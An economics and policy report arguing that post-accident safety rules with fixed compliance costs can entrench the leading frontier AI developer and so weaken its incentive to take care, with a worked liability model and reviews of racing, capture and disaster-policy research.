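# How AI accidents can strengthen the leading firm, and what that does to its incentive to take care

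## The argument and the ideas it uses

When a company's product causes an accident, the company usually pays damages, loses customers and sees its share price fall. Avoiding these losses is one of the main reasons companies take precautions. But accidents also prompt governments to write safety rules, which can burden small companies more than large ones. When that happens, the largest company in a market may recover part of what its accident cost it, so it has less reason to prevent accidents. This matters for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, because legislators are still deciding which rules those companies will face.

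In an invented example, the leading frontier developer, with revenue of $40 billion a year, releases a model that businesses use to keep their accounts. The model has a fault that two more months of testing would have exposed, and it corrupts the records of several thousand businesses. The developer compensates them in full for the $2 billion of damage and loses another $1 billion in profit as customers leave. Within a year the legislature passes a licensing law based on prior approval, under which nobody may sell a new model until a regulator has accepted evidence about its safety. Producing the evidence costs about $400 million a year, whatever the size of the applicant. Two smaller rivals, with revenue of $1 billion each, cannot afford this and leave the market. Their customers move to the leader, which can also charge more now that it has fewer competitors. Over the next ten years the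 leader earns $4 billion more than it would have earned without the law, even after paying for its licence. It ends up $1 billion richer than if the accident had never happened, although it fully compensated the victims and the regulator acted in good faith.

The $4 billion is the entrenchment gain: the rise in the leading firm's future profit caused by rules that hold back its rivals. What a firm expects to lose from an accident after subtracting any such gain is its net stake. The general argument does not require the leader to come out ahead, as it does in this example. It has four premises:

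1. A serious accident makes new safety rules more likely.
2. Those rules burden the leading firm's rivals more than they burden the leading firm.
3. The leading firm's gain offsets a meaningful part of its own loss from the accident.
4. The leading firm foresees this when it decides how much care to take.

If all four hold, the leading firm takes less care than it otherwise would. The "leading firm" is the one with the strongest market position before the accident, whether or not it caused the accident, though the argument is mainly about accidents the leader causes.

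Any of the premises could be false. If the legislature was going to pass the licensing law anyway, the accident adds nothing to the leader's profit. If the law shrinks the whole market, the leader's larger share may be worth less than its old one. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, expects something close to this in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He points to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, after which public and regulatory backlash hurt each country's whole nuclear industry. After a similar AI accident, every developer could lose its reputation, including the leader.

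The section on how accidents lead to rules covers the first two premises, and the section on what an accident costs the firm that causes it covers the third. The report then tests these premises against the histories of medicines and aircraft, and against the AI agent incidents of 2026. Foresight is harder to observe from outside a company. The next section models how much less care the firm takes if it has foresight.

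### Harm, care and liability

Economists call harm external when it falls on people who have no part in the transaction that produced it. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give the example of a factory that pollutes a river, where the government can tax the pollution. Harm to a firm's own customers is a milder problem because, as Shavell (2008) observes in *Liability for Accidents*, customers who understand a risk will pay less for the product, so the risk lowers the price the firm can charge. But if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have bought anything from the model's developer, and so has no price to bargain over.

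Care means spending, testing or delay before release that lowers the chance of an accident. More of it is not always better, because at some point another month of testing costs more than the accidents it prevents. In Shavell's notation, x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm if an accident happens. The total expected cost to society is

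x + p(x)h

and the best level of care, x\*, makes this sum as small as possible. A firm that never has to pay for h, and loses nothing else from an accident, looks only at x and spends nothing.

Liability, the legal duty to compensate victims, can correct this in two ways. Under strict liability, the firm pays h whenever it causes the harm, however careful it was. Its expected cost then equals society's, so it chooses x\*. Under negligence, the firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the courts set the required level at x\*, a firm that spends less must pay h if it causes the harm, while a firm that spends x\* owes nothing, so it again chooses x\*. Under both rules, the threat of payment changes what the firm does before anything goes wrong, which lawyers and economists call deterrence. Strict liability requires the court only to measure the harm, while negligence also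 requires it to establish how much care the firm took and how much it should have taken.

According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), negligence liability already applies to American AI developers by default. Strict liability could conceivably apply too if a court classed frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a populated area, but courts are slow to add to that category.

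Shavell's result for strict liability depends on the firm losing exactly h when an accident happens. The developer in the invented case paid h in full, $2 billion, but still had no financial reason to avoid the accident, because the accident also changed its profits in ways that no court took into account. Lost customers added to its loss, while the entrenchment gain reduced it. If the gain had been $1 billion instead of $4 billion, the developer would have lost $2 billion on balance, which equals the harm it did. Its incentive to take care would then have been about right from society's point of view, though still a third weaker than without the licensing law. A firm can therefore take less care than it otherwise would without taking too little. Whether it takes too little depends on how large its other losses are, which has to be determined from evidence.

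### Why a safety rule can protect the leader

A fixed compliance cost is the same however much a firm sells. The $400 million for licensing evidence is 1% of the leader's revenue and 40% of each rival's. A variable compliance cost grows with sales. For example, a rule requiring people to check one in every thousand of a model's answers would cost firms of any size a roughly similar share of revenue. Most real rules impose both kinds of cost, and whether the leader gains depends largely on the proportion of each.

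An entry barrier is a cost or requirement that falls on new firms and shelters firms already in the market. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms value such barriers more than almost anything else a government can give them. *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, explains that subsidies are less attractive because firms usually have to share them with newcomers. A rule that doesn't require a licence can still be a barrier if it has a grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement.

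Barriers can also protect a technology. In the 1950s, American engineers were working on dozens of types of nuclear reactor. Bryan and Teodoridis recount that by 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission had begun to accept applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and that light water reactors came to dominate the industry, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency.

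By itself, a benefit to industry in such cases is weak evidence that industry controls its regulators, since it may be a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Regulators do sometimes serve the firms they regulate instead of the public, which is called regulatory capture, but writers use the term loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broad definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the process need not be corrupt. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, are much stricter. They require evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

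One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is the American limit on cotton dust in the workplace. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had complied with it, and inferred that they now valued the compliance cost as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, or broad public support for the standard, would also explain why the firms stopped asking.

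The invented case involves no capture by their definition. The legislature wanted to prevent another accident, the regulator wanted sound evidence, and the leader lobbied nobody. The entrenchment gain came from the size of a fixed cost. A captured regulator might increase the gain, but an honest one can also produce it, so replacing the officials would not remove it.

### Four neighbouring arguments

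Much of the writing on competition and AI safety is about racing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, credits Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. In a race, the pressure comes from a rival who may arrive first. The entrenchment gain comes later, through legislation, and even a developer two years ahead of everyone else could benefit from it.

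*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to build more capable AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm is ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the firms can hold back without a government requiring it, because each has its own profits to protect. If the disaster instead left the leader in business and led to a law that removed its competitor, the leader would lose much of its reason for restraint.

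Racing and entrenchment also affect different firms. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The gain from entrenchment can weaken the leading firm's incentive to take care.

Inability to pay is a separate reason for taking too little care. A judgment-proof firm cannot pay the full damages it owes, so the part that victims cannot collect does not deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Larger reserves or compulsory insurance can reduce this problem, but they do not reduce the entrenchment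 gain, and the firm with the most money to pay damages is probably also the one best placed to outlast an expensive licensing system. If the damages bankrupt the leader, however, its owners will not benefit from the weaker competition. The argument therefore applies to accidents serious enough to make a legislature act but small enough for the leader to survive, and to larger ones if the government rescues it. Trout lists the prospect of a rescue, inability to pay, competition and overconfidence among the known reasons for taking too little care, but does not list profit from the rules that follow an accident.

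Firms also lobby for favourable rules when nothing has gone wrong. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory to AI. The theory's name comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because they made money from them. In AI, sincere safety advocates would make the public case for regulation, and established developers would benefit because compliance costs fall mostly on smaller firms. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" when a firm gains from a measure because the measure burdens its competitors more.

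In October 2026, Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, was offering federal lawmakers a draft AI safety bill. According to a Politico report quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only when it could foresee an imminent danger of a disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. Merchant calls the bill a "bad joke". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

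Lobbying for a licensing law does not depend on an accident. If the law passes and weaker rivals leave the market, a later accident would do less to strengthen the leader's position.

Finally, the argument concerns ordinary decisions by people who would much prefer that no accident happened, not deliberate harm. Suppose a safety team asks for eight more weeks of testing. The executives compare the cost of the delay with the damage an accident would do to the company, and agree to five weeks. Their estimate of that damage is somewhat lower because they expect the company to cope better than its competitors with any rules that follow. Deliberately causing an accident would be a very bad gamble, even though the leader in the invented case ended up $1 billion richer. Executives would risk prison, courts could add punitive damages, and nobody could be sure that the legislature would pass a law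 that suited the firm.

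## A model of how much care the leading firm takes

The fourth premise of the argument is that the leading firm foresees the entrenchment gain when it decides how much care to take. A small model can illustrate how much less care it would then take. The model combines standard parts: Shavell's account of accidents and care, a common mathematical form for the effect of spending on risk, and the expected value of a later gain. The numbers are invented, so the way the results change with the assumptions is more informative than the results themselves.

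### The firm's choice

Before it releases a product, the firm spends x on care. The chance of an accident is then

p(x) = a·exp(−kx)

where exp is the exponential function, a is the chance of an accident if the firm takes no care at all, and k measures how well spending works. In the example, a is 20% and k is 0.01, with money counted in millions of dollars. With these values, every $69 million of care halves the chance of an accident. The first $69 million brings it from 20% down to 10%, and the next $69 million brings it down to 5%. Each halving costs the same but removes less risk than the one before, so at some point the firm stops.

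An accident does harm H. The firm pays liability L to the victims and loses a further R in profit because its reputation suffers. L is usually smaller than H. Baniak and Grajzl (2012), in *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, give several reasons: the firm may be unable to pay, the law may cap damages, some victims never sue, and some who sue lose. After the accident, the legislature passes new safety rules with probability q. The rules bring the leading firm an entrenchment gain of G. The firm chooses x to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

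x + p(x)(L + R − qG)

The part in brackets is the net stake, S. If R and G were zero and L equalled H, the model would be Shavell's strict liability case.

With the exponential form, one more million spent on care lowers the chance of an accident by k·p(x), which saves the firm k·p(x)·S. It pays to go on spending while that saving is larger than the million spent, and to stop when k·p(x)·S = 1. The firm therefore settles on an accident chance of

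p = 1/(kS)

and reaches it by spending x = (1/k)·ln(akS), where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds as long as 1/(kS) is below a. If it isn't, the firm spends nothing and the chance stays at a.

So halving the net stake doubles the chance of an accident. The firm's expected loss from accidents, p times S, is always 1/k, or $100 million in the example. A firm with a smaller stake cuts its care until more frequent accidents bring the expected loss back to $100 million. The additional accidents harm victims without leaving the firm worse off.

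### The example in numbers

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm. The firm would pay $4 billion in damages and lose another $1 billion as customers leave. There is a 60% chance that the accident would lead to new rules worth $5 billion to the firm. The expected gain from the rules is 0.6 × $5 billion = $3 billion, so the firm's net stake is $4 billion + $1 billion − $3 billion = $2 billion.

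| What the firm counts as its loss | Net stake ($ million) | Spending on care ($ million) | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm | 10,000 | 300 | 1% |
| Liability and lost reputation | 5,000 | 230 | 2% |
| Liability and lost reputation, minus the expected entrenchment gain | 2,000 | 139 | 5% |

The prospect of the entrenchment gain leads the firm to spend about $92 million less on care, and expected harm rises from $200 million to $500 million. Shavell measures the cost to society as spending on care plus expected harm, which comes to about $400 million in the first row, $430 million in the second and $639 million in the third. Incomplete liability alone adds about $31 million to this cost, and the entrenchment gain adds another $208 million. The entrenchment gain adds so much more because the firm has already dropped the least useful precautions and is now dropping better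 ones.

The ratio between 2% and 5% doesn't depend on a or k. The expected gain multiplies the chance of an accident by (L + R)/(L + R − qG), which depends only on the share of its loss that the firm expects to recover. If the expected gain offsets a tenth of the loss, accidents become 11% more likely. If it offsets half, they become twice as likely, and if it offsets four fifths, five times as likely. The result therefore depends heavily on the third premise, that the gain offsets a meaningful part of the leader's loss. If R were $6 billion instead of $1 billion, the same gain would raise the chance of an accident only from 1% to 1.4%. The section on what an accident costs the firm that causes it covers the evidence on R.

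The firm stops spending on care when its net stake falls to $500 million, because the first $1 million of care lowers the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points, and 0.2% of $500 million is $1 million. In the example, this would happen if the rules were worth $7.5 billion to the firm, or if they were 90% likely to follow an accident. When the net stake is between zero and $500 million, the firm would rather not have an accident but won't pay anything to avoid one. If the rules were worth more than about $8.3 billion, the net stake would be negative, and on these figures, which leave out prison and punitive damages, the firm would prefer to have the accident.

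The developer in the first section's invented example lost $3 billion from the accident and gained $4 billion from the licensing law, but it could not have known beforehand that the law would pass. If it had put the chance at 60%, its net stake would have been $3,000 million − 0.6 × $4,000 million = $600 million. With the same a and k, it would have spent $18 million on care and accepted a 17% chance of an accident. A firm can therefore gain from an accident overall and still have had some reason to prevent it, though in this example the reason was very weak.

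### Changing the assumptions

So far the model has assumed that the rules pass only if there is an accident. Suppose instead that the legislature would pass them with probability 0.4 even without one. The leader then expects to gain $2 billion from the rules whether or not an accident happens, so that money doesn't affect how much care it takes. An accident raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.6, which adds only (0.6 − 0.4) × 5,000 = 1,000. The net stake is 4,000, the leader spends $208 million on care, and the chance of an accident is 2.5%, half of what it was. The first premise, that an accident makes rules more likely, therefore matters as much as the size of the gain.

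Imperfect foresight also shrinks the effect. Executives who give the gain only half its true weight, perhaps because they doubt they can predict what a legislature will do, act as if the net stake were 3,500. The chance of an accident is then 2.9%. If they foresee none of the gain, the chance stays at 2%, even if the firm later collects the full $5 billion.

Things that this calculation leaves out may also influence a firm. Trout asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He expects that their chief executives, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, would not act much differently, and concludes that much more than a shortage of money to pay victims influences their behavior. One such influence he has in mind is the race for market share. If racing doubled the cost of care, the 2% in the table would become 4% and the 5% would become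 10%. Both figures would be worse, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

Conscience has the opposite effect. If executives dread an accident as though it cost $3 billion more than the accounts show, the net stake is 8,000 without the entrenchment gain and 5,000 with it. The entrenchment gain then raises the chance of an accident from 1.25% to 2%, an increase of 60%, which is still large but smaller than the increase in the table.

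The form of liability matters too, because under negligence an entrenchment gain can make the firm cut its care abruptly. Suppose the courts require $300 million of care and a firm that spends this much owes no damages. Without the gain, complying costs the firm $310 million, which includes a 1% chance of losing $1 billion in reputation. Spending only $230 million and paying damages if an accident happens would cost it $330 million on average, so it complies. With the expected gain subtracted, complying costs $280 million, while spending $139 million and risking damages costs $239 million. The firm therefore stops meeting the standard, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 5%. Under strict liability, the gain would have raised it from 2% to 5%. Higher damages could restore the firm's care under either rule, as the section on liability that offsets the gain explains.

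The level of care that is best for society can also change. In the example, it leaves a 1% chance of an accident, assuming that the new rules are neither good nor bad for the public. If the rules are worth $2 billion more to the public than they cost, for example because they prevent later accidents, an accident that brings them about does less net damage (in $ million): 10,000 − 0.6 × 2,000 = 8,800. The best accident chance is then 1.1%. If the rules cost the public $2 billion more than they are worth, it is 0.9%. The leader's 5% would be best for society only if the rules had a net value to the public of more than $13 billion and would not have come without an accident. The calculation leaves out any part of the leader's gain that comes at the expense of rivals and customers.

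### Rivals and total risk

The same rules give the leader's rivals a reason to take more care. A rival that is identical to the leader, except that it expects to lose $3 billion if the rules pass, has a net stake of $6,800 million (4,000 + 1,000 + 0.6 × 3,000). It spends $261 million on care, and its chance of an accident is about 1.5%.

Public safety depends on the two firms' combined chance of an accident. If no rules were in prospect, each firm would have a 2% chance, for a total of 4%. When the prospect of rules raises the leader's chance to 5% and lowers the rival's to 1.5%, the total rises to 6.5%. If the rules are worth only $1 billion to the leader and still cost the rival $3 billion, the leader's net stake is $4.4 billion and its accident chance is 2.3%. The total is then 3.7%, which is lower than with no rules in prospect. With these figures, the prospect of rules reduces total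 risk as long as the leader's gain is less than about $1.7 billion.

If the leader gains what the rival loses, total risk always rises, because reducing a firm's stake changes its accident chance more than increasing the stake by the same amount. If the leader gains $3 billion and the rival loses $3 billion, the leader's chance rises to 3.1% and the rival's falls to 1.5%, for a total of 4.6%. Total risk can fall only if the rules cost rivals more profit than the leader gains. This is quite possible, since the money a rival spends on compliance doesn't go to the leader. Having more rivals helps for the same reason. With the leader's gain back at $5 billion, it takes six rivals, each losing $3 billion, to bring the total slightly below where it started.

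Small rivals may be judgment-proof and not respond at all. In this example, liability and lost reputation would already wipe out a company worth $4 billion, so the prospect of losing another $3 billion to new rules gives it nothing more to lose. In a market with one large firm and several companies that a serious accident would bankrupt, the leader would take less care and no rival would take more.

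### Sharing safety methods

The leader can also gain from an accident that a rival causes, and it then pays no damages. If the legislature would respond the same way regardless of who was at fault, the leader's expected gain from such an accident is the full 0.6 × $5 billion = $3 billion. Suppose the leader has developed a test that would cut a rival's accident chance from 2% to 1%. Giving the test away would cost the leader 1% of $3 billion, or $30 million, in expected gain. Trout counts spillovers among the reasons why AI companies do too little safety research, since a company that pays for the research cannot charge everyone who benefits. If accidents also entrench the leader, sharing research that makes rivals safer reduces the leader's own expected gain.

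Shared reputation has the opposite effect. Baniak and Grajzl recall that when bacteria from a single farm contaminated bagged spinach in the United States, sales fell for the whole industry. In their model, every firm loses whenever any firm has an accident, and each further accident hurts more than the last. If this effect is strong enough, all the firms take precautions, even where liability alone would not persuade any of them to. If it is weak, none do, and in between, only some do. The leader in the example gains or loses from a rival's accident depending on whether the rules help it more than the lost trust hurts it. If the accident cost it $4 billion in lost trust, it would lose $1 billion on balance, even after its gain from the rules, and giving away the test would be worth $10 million to it.

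Warnings about danger raise a similar problem. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from this case and models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Publishing the evidence helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead, and the competitor may speed up its own research. The laboratory's reward for publishing is its own loss from an accident multiplied by the reduction in risk, plus any subsidy for reporting. Ding finds that without a subsidy, voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident even though they sometimes provoke the competitor. This is because a laboratory that would itself be harmed by the accident will warn only when the added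 protection lowers the risk more than the competitor's response raises it.

Ding's model does not include rules introduced after an accident. If it did, any gain from entrenchment would reduce the laboratory's own loss from an accident, and so its reward for warning anyone. A laboratory whose expected gain cancelled its loss would stay silent. A subsidy could replace the missing reward, and Ding finds that a limited subsidy reduces accident risk when the laboratory's own stake in the accident is small. Too large a subsidy does net harm because it prompts warnings whose benefit is outweighed by the acceleration they provoke.

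### What published models include

Several published models cover parts of this chain. Some suggest where an entrenchment gain could come from, and others give reasons to expect a loss.

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a new company trying to enter a market against an established AI developer. Each company divides its training data between making its model useful and making it safe, and its reputation suffers if safety violations exceed a threshold. The established company faces a stricter threshold because regulators and the public watch it more closely. It has to give up some performance for safety, so the newcomer can match its performance with less data. Even if the established company had unlimited data, the newcomer would need only a finite amount.

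In this setting, scrutiny of the leader helps its rivals. If an accident brought rules that applied only to the largest developer, G could be negative, and the leader would take more care than if it expected no rules. But the same model also contains a source of entrenchment gain, because the newcomer loses some of its advantage and needs more data when the two thresholds move closer together. Jagadeesan and colleagues take values from research on language models. With those values, and assuming the established company has unlimited data, halving the gap between the thresholds multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight at first and by about fifteen when the gap is smaller. A law that held every company to the leader's standard after an accident would close the gap. The model keeps the thresholds fixed, so it does not include such a law.

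*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. The firms then negotiate their fees with the provider, add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower accident costs takes business from the others. The provider may invest too little, because it can recover only part of the value its safety work creates for the firms through the fees it negotiates.

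Part of Tsoy's mathematics would support an entrenchment gain. Each firm's profit rises when its competitors' costs rise, and rises more when their products are close substitutes. A rule that mainly raised rivals' costs would therefore benefit a leader most if its customers could easily switch to those rivals. However, Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that none can drive the others out of the market, and leaves catastrophic risks aside. Regulation in the model is a minimum safety level that the regulator sets from outside and enforces perfectly. Accidents can lead to penalties but not to new rules.

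Tsoy's treatment of risk also suggests that the increase in accidents could be much smaller than the rise from 2% to 5% in the worked example. The example assumes that a given amount of extra spending always halves the chance of an accident. In Tsoy's model, risk falls as a power of the amount of safety data, so each halving costs more than the one before. If care worked in this way, a fall in the net stake from 5,000 to 2,000 would multiply the chance of an accident by 2.5^(β/(1+β)), where β measures how quickly risk falls with data. For β = 1 this factor is 1.6, compared with 2.5 in the example. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a value of 0.34 for how language models' performance improves with data, and if safety improved equally slowly, the factor would be 1.3. In all three cases, the leader takes less care when its net stake falls.

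The rules that follow an accident may also fail to make products safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. In the paper's simplest example, the finished product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49, the developer knows that the specialist must meet the requirement however little the developer invests. If the two companies share revenue equally, the formulas imply that the developer cuts its safety investment from 0.25 to zero, and the finished product's safety level falls to 0.49.

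Stronger requirements on both companies have the opposite effect. When the regulator demands 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety rises and both companies earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. A developer's support for new rules after an accident is therefore weak evidence that it expects them to hurt its rivals. But if the accident led to the rules, this kind of gain would lower the developer's net stake just as an entrenchment gain does. In the model, the regulator announces the requirements before anyone invests, and accidents don't influence them.

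In two other models, the rules either work against an unsafe leader or leave its position unchanged. In *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), a regulator can slow down any company it catches neglecting safety, whether or not an accident has happened, which gives the company's competitor a better chance of winning the market. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that many people expect to make AI developers more cautious. A disaster harms the leader and the follower equally in this model, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares the value of leading with the value of following. A warning shot changes the race only if it changes these values, for example by prompting regulators to impose liability. The model does not include an entrenchment gain, which would also change these values because it goes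 to the leader alone.

No published model appears to combine an accident that triggers a rule, a rule that raises the leading firm's profits, and a firm that chooses its care with both in mind. The nearest is probably in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008), which seeks to explain why some companies do more for the environment than the law requires. In it, the government wants to act in the public interest but doesn't know how much a cleaner technology costs. One firm can use the technology more cheaply than its rival. When that firm adopts it voluntarily, the government concludes that the cost must be bearable and makes the technology compulsory for everyone. The efficient firm's costs go up, but its rival's go up more.

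In one of Denicolò's examples, two similar firms compete on quantity, and the efficient firm gains from such a rule if its rival's cost per unit rises by more than twice as much as its own. If its own unit cost rises by an eighth of the highest price any customer would pay, and its rival's by three eighths, its profit increases by 27%. In a second example, the rule keeps a possible newcomer out of the market, and the established firm gains as long as its unit cost rises by less than a third of that highest price.

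In Denicolò's model, the leading firm gets the profitable rule by taking more care than it has to. Something like this may have happened in 1992, when California tightened its requirements for petrol. Arco, the largest firm, supported the change, although the industry association strongly opposed it. A frontier developer with unusually good safety practices might likewise persuade a legislature to require them of everyone. The rules would then be more likely even without an accident, so an accident would add less to the developer's profit. If the developer's good conduct made the rules as likely without an accident as with one, the net stake in the worked example would return to $5 billion. The chance of an accident would return to 2% or less, because taking care would now itself be profitable.

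## How accidents lead to rules, and how rules can favour established firms

The argument's first two premises are that a serious accident makes new safety rules more likely, and that those rules burden the leading firm's rivals more than the leader. Political scientists have studied how disasters affect policy, and economists have studied who gains from regulation. Both have found many cases in which these premises fail.

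### When a disaster changes policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that forces a problem onto a government's agenda. The term comes from John Kingdon, who described policymaking as three largely independent streams: problems, worked-out policy ideas, and the political mood. Occasionally, a disaster or other event opens a window for someone to match a problem with a ready solution while the mood is favourable.

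In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He counted an event as potentially focusing if it was rare and harmful, struck a particular place or community, and became known to officials and the public at the same time. He included the word "potentially" because nobody can tell how much an event will influence the agenda until afterwards. In his early work, he also assumed that a disaster would make the causes of a problem clearer, and so help governments to fix it. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he calls this assumption too mechanical. A disaster can break a deadlock or speed up a change that was already under way, but it does not guarantee that any policy will change.

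The attention an accident gets depends on more than the amount of harm. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, television showed oil-covered wildlife in a landscape that Americans thought of as untouched. Birkland suspects that the same spill in an industrial area would have seemed much less shocking. A plane crash also gets more attention than a larger number of deaths spread over many car accidents, and two crashes close together look like a trend.

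When laws do follow, they often consist of proposals that people already wanted to pass. The political right had wanted many provisions of the USA Patriot Act for years before Congress passed it, within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The official commission on the attacks started more than a year after them and reported in 2004, too late to influence the main laws. The hijackers had carried box cutters through airport checkpoints and forced their way into unlocked cockpits. Congress dealt with both weaknesses, but people in aviation also used the attacks to promote better bomb detection and tighter controls on airport staff. After school shootings, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for prevention. Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and funding for school security, which were within its powers.

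After an accident, a leading firm that already has a draft bill can offer it to legislators while the issue still has their attention. A small rival with no policy staff probably can't. But the firm's critics may have their own draft, and opponents of any new law can try to delay it until attention fades.

The American nuclear industry may have collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many Americans blame for the collapse. Trout uses the accident as an example of a backlash that hurt every firm, but Birkland points to work by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that sceptical regulators and congressional committees had replaced the industry's old allies by the mid-1970s. In their view, civilian nuclear power was "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974. If they are right, the backlash of 1979 is weaker evidence than it looks that accidents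 produce strict rules or that they ruin whole industries.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested the link between disasters and policy across 85 countries. Governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 in 22 activities that reduce the risk from floods, storms and other natural hazards. The researchers compared each country's change in score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with its disasters in the earlier period. Scores rose in 63 countries, but countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. Australia's death toll was well above its long-term average and Canada's was below its average, yet policy barely changed in either country.

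An industrial accident may have more effect, because there is a company to blame and a product to regulate. Self-reported scores are also a crude measure. Even so, the study shows a weakness in arguments from individual cases. When most governments are tightening their rules anyway, a new rule will follow almost any disaster. If an accident raises the probability of new rules from 55% to 60%, a law that follows will look like a consequence of the accident, although the accident contributed very little. Legislatures are already considering many AI rules, so the same caution applies to laws that follow AI accidents.

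### How a rule can help a firm that has to obey it

Suppose a rule requires every developer to run a safety laboratory that costs $10 million a year. This is 10% of revenue for a firm with annual revenue of $100 million, and 0.2% for a firm with $5 billion. If both firms charge $10 a unit, the laboratory adds $1 to the small firm's cost per unit and 2 cents to the large firm's.

The large firm has also paid $10 million for a laboratory, so that inequality alone doesn't make it richer. Suppose both firms keep 15% of revenue as profit. The small firm's profit falls from $15 million to $5 million, but it stays in business, and because the laboratory costs the same however much the firm sells, the firm has no new reason to raise its price. If the laboratory cost $20 million, the small firm would lose $5 million a year and close. Half its customers might then move to the large firm, bringing $50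 million in revenue and $7.5 million in profit. The large firm would still be $12.5 million worse off, and at least three such rivals would have to close before it came out ahead.

Higher prices can matter far more. A price rise of 1% would bring the large firm an extra $50 million if it lost no customers. A fixed cost is therefore most valuable to the leader when it removes rivals that were keeping prices down or would have done so after a few more years of growth. Some AI laws avoid this problem by applying only to developers above a certain size (see the section on safety rules that do not reward the firm at fault).

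The leader can also gain when no rival leaves. According to Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, the older theory dealt mainly with variable costs, and its first formal model came from Salop and Scheffman, whose *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) describes a dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Each small firm keeps selling until the cost of one more unit equals the market price, and the dominant firm serves the remaining customers. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less, so the dominant firm can charge more. Even if its own costs rise too, the dominant firm gains if the price it can get for its original output rises by more than its average cost.

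For example, suppose that for every $1 on the price, customers buy 10 fewer units and the small firms supply 30 more. A rule then adds $4 a unit to the small firms' costs and $1 to the dominant firm's. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

$4 × 30/(30 + 10) = $3

and the firm earns $2 more on each unit. If customers were more sensitive and bought 90 fewer units for every $1, the price would rise by only $1 and the firm would gain nothing. If they refused to pay any more at all, it would lose $1 on each unit.

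Salop and Scheffman studied firms that deliberately raise their rivals' costs. One of their examples is an industry-wide wage agreement, which raises costs more for small firms that depend on labour than for a large firm that depends on machines. Another is a compulsory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the leading firm almost nothing. The standard has the same effect on costs if a legislature imposes it for its own reasons.

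Other economists doubt that the theory describes many real cases. Coate and Kleit applied it to two well-known antitrust cases and found that the facts did not fit its requirements. They accept it as valid in theory but consider its practical uses "extremely limited". Their criticism concerns what firms can do to one another through suppliers and distributors. A law can achieve more because every rival has to obey it, but the leader still needs customers who will accept a higher price.

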